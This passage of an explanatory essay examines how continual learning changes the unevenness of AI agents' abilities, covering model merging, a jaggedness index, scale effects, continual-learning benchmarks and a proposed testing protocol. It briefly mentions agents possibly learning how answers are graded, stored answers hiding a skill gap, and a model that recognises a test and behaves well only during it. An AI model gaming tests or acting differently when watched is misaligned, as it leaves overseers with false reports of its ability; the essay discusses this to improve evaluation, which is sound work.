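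They got much of this improvement by choosing carefully what the merged model practised. They picked questions that a specialist could answer and the original model couldn't, and gave each specialist equal weight however long its answers were. When they let longer answers count for more, the main stage of training kept only 60.7% of the gain, down from 91.3%. The business tasks then got the largest share of the training, yet the model ended up worse at them than the original. A developer who pooled lessons in proportion to how much data each job produced could make a similar mistake. Equal weighting partly corrects for uneven use, but it can't help with jobs that nobody gives the agents.

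The merging itself was cheap. Liang and colleagues used 585 hours of graphics processor time, which would cost about $1,750 at an assumed $3 an hour. Chang and colleagues' final training run took 89 hours on newer processors. But both methods need specialists built from the same original model, so a developer who switches to a new model may have to retrain them all. Both also reuse questions from the specialists' training, which in a real firm could include confidential work.

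Averaging might also work less well for a fleet of thousands than for six specialists. In a plain average of the original model and six specialists, each specialist counts for a seventh. With 1,000 specialists, each would count for about a thousandth, and a lesson that only one had learned might almost disappear. The six specialists also learned from questions their developers chose, not from months of messy work for customers.

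### One copy or the whole fleet?

People's abilities are also very uneven. A good surgeon may be bad at tax law, but this isn't a problem because the hospital also employs accountants. A firm's abilities are more even than its members' as long as it sends each job to someone who can do it. Firms can also rearrange work around AI's strengths. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies, where people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces.

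Chang and colleagues' results show how much a fleet of specialists depends on assigning jobs well. With a dispatcher that sent each question to the best specialist for its subject, their five specialists would average 70.9, slightly above the merged model's 69.8. Random assignment would lower the average to 62.2. An AI dispatcher would therefore need good records of what each copy can do.

A fleet of identical copies has the same gaps in ability as a single copy. Patel observes that people differ enormously in how much they contribute at work, while copies of one model are about equally capable. A thousand people will probably include someone who can read a logarithmic chart, but if one copy of a model can't read it, neither can the other 999. The fleet's abilities can become more even than each copy's only if the copies learn different things.

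Some jobs also need several skills at once. Resolving a complaint about a wrong tax bill, for example, may require understanding both the tax rule and the software that applied it. Two specialized models can exchange notes, but each may leave out a detail the other needs. A merged model could consider the rule and the software together.

The fair comparison depends on what the AI would replace. An employer choosing between an agent and a bookkeeper should judge the single copy that would do the work, along with any specialists it can call on. For the effect on a whole industry, it is better to compare the fleet with firms. Comparing a fleet that has a specialist for everything with one human worker makes AI look more even than it is, while comparing one specialized copy with a whole firm makes it look less even than it is.

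## Measuring the ability profile of a system that keeps learning

Developers usually release a model with a model card that reports its test scores. In the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2025) compares these cards to the nutrition labels on food. A nutrition label stays accurate because the food in the tin stays the same, but an agent that learns from its work keeps changing, so its card soon describes an earlier version.

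Copies of the agent also develop different abilities, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out. Suppose one of two identical copies of an accounting agent spends six months entering invoices for the flour mill, while the other writes to a law firm's clients who haven't paid. The first may become better at keeping stock records and the second at writing tactful letters, so each business needs a profile of its own copy. One profile would be enough only if the copies pooled everything they learned.

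### Turning a profile into a number

To say whether experience has made an agent more even, a tester needs a measure of unevenness. Morris and colleagues propose one that starts with the distance between the model and people on each task *i*:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A *z* of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. To stop one extreme result from dominating the profile, they cap *z* at some limit *C*, such as 3:

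*z*′ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, *z*ᵢ))

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these capped values over all *N* tasks, where *z̄*′ is their average:

*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*′ᵢ − *z̄*′)²]

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the AIME mathematics contest was 6.96 points above the human experts' average. The experts' standard deviation was 3.5, so the model's *z* is 6.96 / 3.5, or 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it was 23.2 percentage points below the human average, and the standard deviation was 22.8, which gives −1.02. Morris and colleagues make the same calculation for its successor:

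| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

They subtract the old index from the new one to get a trend, Δ*J*. It is about −0.6 here, so on these two tests Gemini became more capable and its abilities became more even. The same subtraction would work for a single agent measured before and after a month at work.

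*J* can't replace the profile, because it doesn't measure how good the model is. A model that is 2 standard deviations below people at everything has a *J* of 0, and so does one that is 2 above. The cap can also hide unevenness, because a model that is 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above at another is scored as 3 on both. *J* also depends on which people the tester picks as the baseline. Ordinary adults would do much worse at the AIME than the experts did, so Gemini would look more jagged compared with them.

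The tests' maximum scores also affect *J*. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a *J* of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro could improve by less than two questions in mathematics but by 59 percentage points on the puzzles, which made it easier for its successor to look more even.

Morris and colleagues measure the model without tools but suggest that measuring the whole system could be useful too. For an agent that learns through notes, only measuring the whole system makes sense. They also suggest comparing the tested profile with the one users experience, since users differ in what they ask for and how well they ask.

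They expect AI to stay jagged but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its learning at its weaknesses until none were left. If that started to happen, *J* should fall as the system gained experience.

### Two ways for an average to rise

Suppose an agent scores 90 at coding, 80 at mathematics, 40 at video editing and 30 at event planning. In one scenario, experience removes half of its shortfall in every domain. In the other, it removes 80% of the shortfall in coding, 50% in mathematics, 10% in video editing and none in event planning.

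| | Start | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Video editing | 40 | 70 | 46 |
| Event planning | 30 | 65 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| Standard deviation | 25.5 | 12.7 | 28.7 |

The average rises in both cases, but only the first profile becomes more even. In the second case, a company that published only the average could truthfully report a 6-point improvement, but that improvement would not help a customer who needed an event planner.

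The first result is less impressive than it looks, because scores can't exceed 100. If an agent removes the same share *r* of its shortfall from 100 in every ability, the gaps between its scores also shrink by that share. For example, halving every shortfall halves the standard deviation, even though the agent has improved proportionally no faster where it was weak than where it was strong.

Other scales treat the top end differently. Log odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, stretch out the scores near 0 and 100. A tester can also count how many times the error rate has halved from 100%. On that scale, going from 10% errors to 5% is as big a step as going from 70% to 35%. These are the standard deviations of the same profiles:

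| Scale | Start | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out of 100 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 28.7 |
| Log odds | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.89 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1.16 | 1.16 | 2.07 |

The agent with unequal shares becomes more uneven on every scale. Whether the other agent becomes more even depends on the scale, and the right scale depends on what the reader wants to know. For a customer who pays for mistakes, points are the right scale, since 35 fewer failed events per hundred matter more than 5 fewer failed programs. For someone who wants to know whether the agent learns equally well everywhere, it is better to count how many times the failure rate halves. But neither log scale works once the agent gets everything right. The best solution is a test whose tasks get steadily harder without a ceiling, where the score is the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half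 the time.

This choice can change the verdict on a real system. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. In one run, the agents kept their history and the skills they had written. In the other, the researchers wiped both before every task. Here are the averages over the five fields, and the spreads calculated from the paper's scores:

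| Model | Average, without → with experience | Spread in points | Spread in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 21.0 → 27.9 | 7.9 → 8.6 | 0.53 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.7 → 64.1 | 13.1 → 8.9 | 0.55 → 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.2 → 61.2 | 12.0 → 9.8 | 0.50 → 0.42 |

GPT-4o became slightly more uneven when measured in points but more even when measured in log odds. The two stronger models became more even on both scales, unlike Sonnet 4.6 in the six areas that Asawa and colleagues tested. For GPT-5.3-Codex, most of this change came from healthcare, its weakest field, where its score rose from 38 to 61.

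That rise may partly reflect the agents learning how answers were graded. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions that required an exact answer, and learning the expected format could help explain that jump. Each field also had its own sequence of 100 tasks, so the agents got equal practice in all five fields, which real customers wouldn't give them. Because the sequences were separate, the comparison can't show whether learning law made an agent worse at mathematics.

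### Testing the path

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if the tester picks the wrong moment. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gave a mid-sized open model the memory system Mem0 and let it collect memories from up to 256 training dialogues. Along the way, the model repeatedly answered the same 50 questions, and its score was compared with that of a copy whose memory had been cleared. Memory raised the score by 7 percentage points after 64 dialogues, but lowered it by 10 points after 128 and by 14 after 256. When a second set of runs was added, the early gain shrank to 3 points, while the later losses stayed above 10.

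Someone who tested this agent only after 64 dialogues would have recommended the memory system. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) similarly object that most reported gains from methods for improving agents come from optimizing an agent once against a fixed benchmark, which doesn't show whether the gains build up with further optimization.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would test an agent's trajectory, meaning how its behavior changes as it gains experience. Their profile covers both what a system can do and what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. Either can change in unexpected ways. For example, when one developer rewarded a "Nerdy" chat personality, the model also mentioned goblins more often.

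One of two proposed tools is a sandbox in which many copies of an agent go through long simulated careers before release. Testers can script the work, simulate users who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, they pause the agent's learning, test its abilities and propensities, and then resume it. The results map the profiles the agent can reach. They should show how often ordinary use leads to a bad profile and how much effort an attacker would need to cause one.

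The other tool is a forecasting program trained on the sandbox runs. It predicts an agent's later profile from its present state and upcoming work. If agents in the sandbox usually get worse at writing letters after spending a whole winter on invoices, the program could warn the flour mill in January, before any customer has received a bad letter. One small precedent is a statistical model that predicts how an LLM's behavior shifts as evidence builds up in its context window.

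Neither tool will work if learning is too erratic. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If two nearly identical agents started 0.1 points apart and the gap doubled every week, they would be almost 13 points apart after seven weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

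An agent might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behavior depending on its early experience, and the sandbox might reveal only some of them. If one working history in a thousand leads to a bad profile, a test of 300 simulated histories has a 74% chance of missing it. With a million copies in use, about 1,000 would develop that profile. Good test runs therefore can't rule out a problem, however many there are, though a single bad run is enough to prove that one exists.

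Developers could make learning easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make similar agents converge, limits on how much experience an agent may accumulate, and circuit breakers that pause or undo learning when forecasts become unreliable. Each would probably also restrict what the agent can learn, which is a drawback if the goal is to repair its deepest weaknesses.

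They also answer several objections, including that developers already explore what a model might become by fine-tuning it and trying to provoke bad behavior before release. They reply that this ignores the particular experiences each copy will have later. To the objection that filters on a model's output are enough, they reply that filters can block clearly harmful text but may miss a new ability or tendency, or detect it too late. This reply applies even more strongly to jaggedness, since no filter would detect that an agent had become worse at tax work.

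A third objection is that continual-learning researchers already test their systems after every step. They can do so because those systems learn a few well-defined tasks, but a general agent has too many abilities and too many separate copies to test this way. Some critics add that users can already build agents that no developer has tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and think the same methods would help with those agents.

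They say the least in reply to the view that any general learning system will be unpredictable. They accept that it may be true and call for experiments to test it. That is reasonable, but the sandboxes have only been proposed, and nobody knows how well a simulated career predicts a real one.

### When the test becomes a lesson

According to Chan's talk, how much testing a learning system needs depends on how many versions there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In another scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Current test suites are far too expensive to run on each version.

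An agent that is tested often may also learn from the tests. If it takes the same exam every Friday, the answers could end up in its notes. Something like this happened on a small scale in the Mem0 experiment. The system kept writing memories during the 50 questions, so the two copies' scores differed slightly even before the training dialogues began. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. That doesn't work for informal tests on the job, such as a manager's monthly review, because the agent is supposed to learn from them.

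Chan suggests two techniques that might still work. The first uses classifiers to check a model's behavior while people are using it. In an update of the talk, Chan (2026) adds that simple probes of a model's internal activity can do this about as well as a second language model and cost a fraction as much to run. The second, metamorphic testing, checks whether answers stay the same when they should. A self-driving car should follow traffic law equally well by day and by night, even after the law changes. An accounting agent should calculate the same tax whether an invoice lists its items by date or by price.

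Such a test is easy to repeat because it doesn't need a new answer key every time the rules change. But an agent that makes the same mistake both times will pass, so the test measures consistency rather than ability. Chan says that nobody had yet applied either technique to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough. Chan ends the talk by asking for fast tests that use few resources and that models neither overfit to nor recognize, since a model that recognized a test might behave well only during it.

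### A protocol for an agent at work

A firm that wants to know what experience has done to its agent's profile could test it like this:

1. Before the agent starts work, test it on a broad set of abilities, including ones the job won't use.
2. After three months, copy the agent, stop the copy from learning, and test it with new questions of the same difficulty.
3. Ask these questions with the agent's notes and saved files switched on, then with them switched off. If training has changed its weights, test the original weights too.
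4. For abilities the job uses, include both variants of tasks the agent has already done and new tasks that need the same ability.
5. Retest the abilities that the job doesn't use.
6. Delete the copy, and repeat the whole procedure after another three months.

Suppose three agents each started with 40 at video editing and 90 at coding, and all three now score 75 on familiar editing tasks. The protocol might give these results:

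| Test after three months | Saved old answers | Wrote down a general method | Trained its weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar editing tasks, notes on | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| New editing tasks, notes on | 42 | 70 | 70 |
| New editing tasks, notes off | 40 | 40 | 68 |
| Coding | 90 | 90 | 71 |

The agent that saved old answers still has its gap, but the stored answers hide it. The agent that wrote down a method can edit well as long as the harness loads its notes. The agent that trained its weights has nearly closed the gap but lost 19 points at coding, so its employer has to decide whether the gain was worth the loss. All three agents would have scored the same on a test of only familiar editing tasks.

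If an agent's weights haven't changed, it should score the same without its notes as it did before it started work. A clear difference suggests that the developer has quietly replaced the model or that the second set of questions was harder.

The measured spread also depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions per ability, an agent whose true score was 60 on all four abilities would typically show a spread of about 4 points by chance. A smaller change in spread is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

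*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends some further controls. Another copy of the agent could receive its full history as plain text, to show whether organized notes work better than a long context. All copies should get the same tools and computation. When notes fail to help, testers can check whether the agent stored the lesson, retrieved it, used it and got a better result. Fixing an earlier step won't help if a later one still fails. Testers should also change a rule halfway through and count how many jobs the agent takes to stop following the old one.

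Existing benchmarks together cover most of the protocol, but each covers only part of it. Asawa and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Epoch AI's board game all compare agents with and without their accumulated experience. Asawa and colleagues also separate the gains an agent makes within one setting from those it keeps when the setting changes. By that measure, a notepad gave Sonnet 4.6 the most durable learning, while GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context learned within each setting but carried almost nothing over. *Continual Learning Exam* keeps memory on throughout its main runs, but it lets testers start at any level and repeat or mix the tasks, so they could add a comparison with agents that have no accumulated experience.

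To test ability on new tasks, Continual-ARC uses puzzles the learner has never seen. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has agents in simulated physical settings practise two basic tasks and then try a harder one that combines them. It compares the results with attempts made without practice.

Fewer benchmarks check old abilities. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) measures how much robot models forget of earlier tasks and, separately, how well they keep the skills they had before the training began. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* covers all three in one framework and tests both job knowledge and memory of a user's preferences.

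These benchmarks give agents different amounts of context, computation and feedback, so their scores aren't comparable. They also cover far fewer abilities than a full profile. The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues is broad enough, but its published scores are for two separate models. Running it on one agent before and after a few months of work would directly measure whether experience makes its abilities more even.
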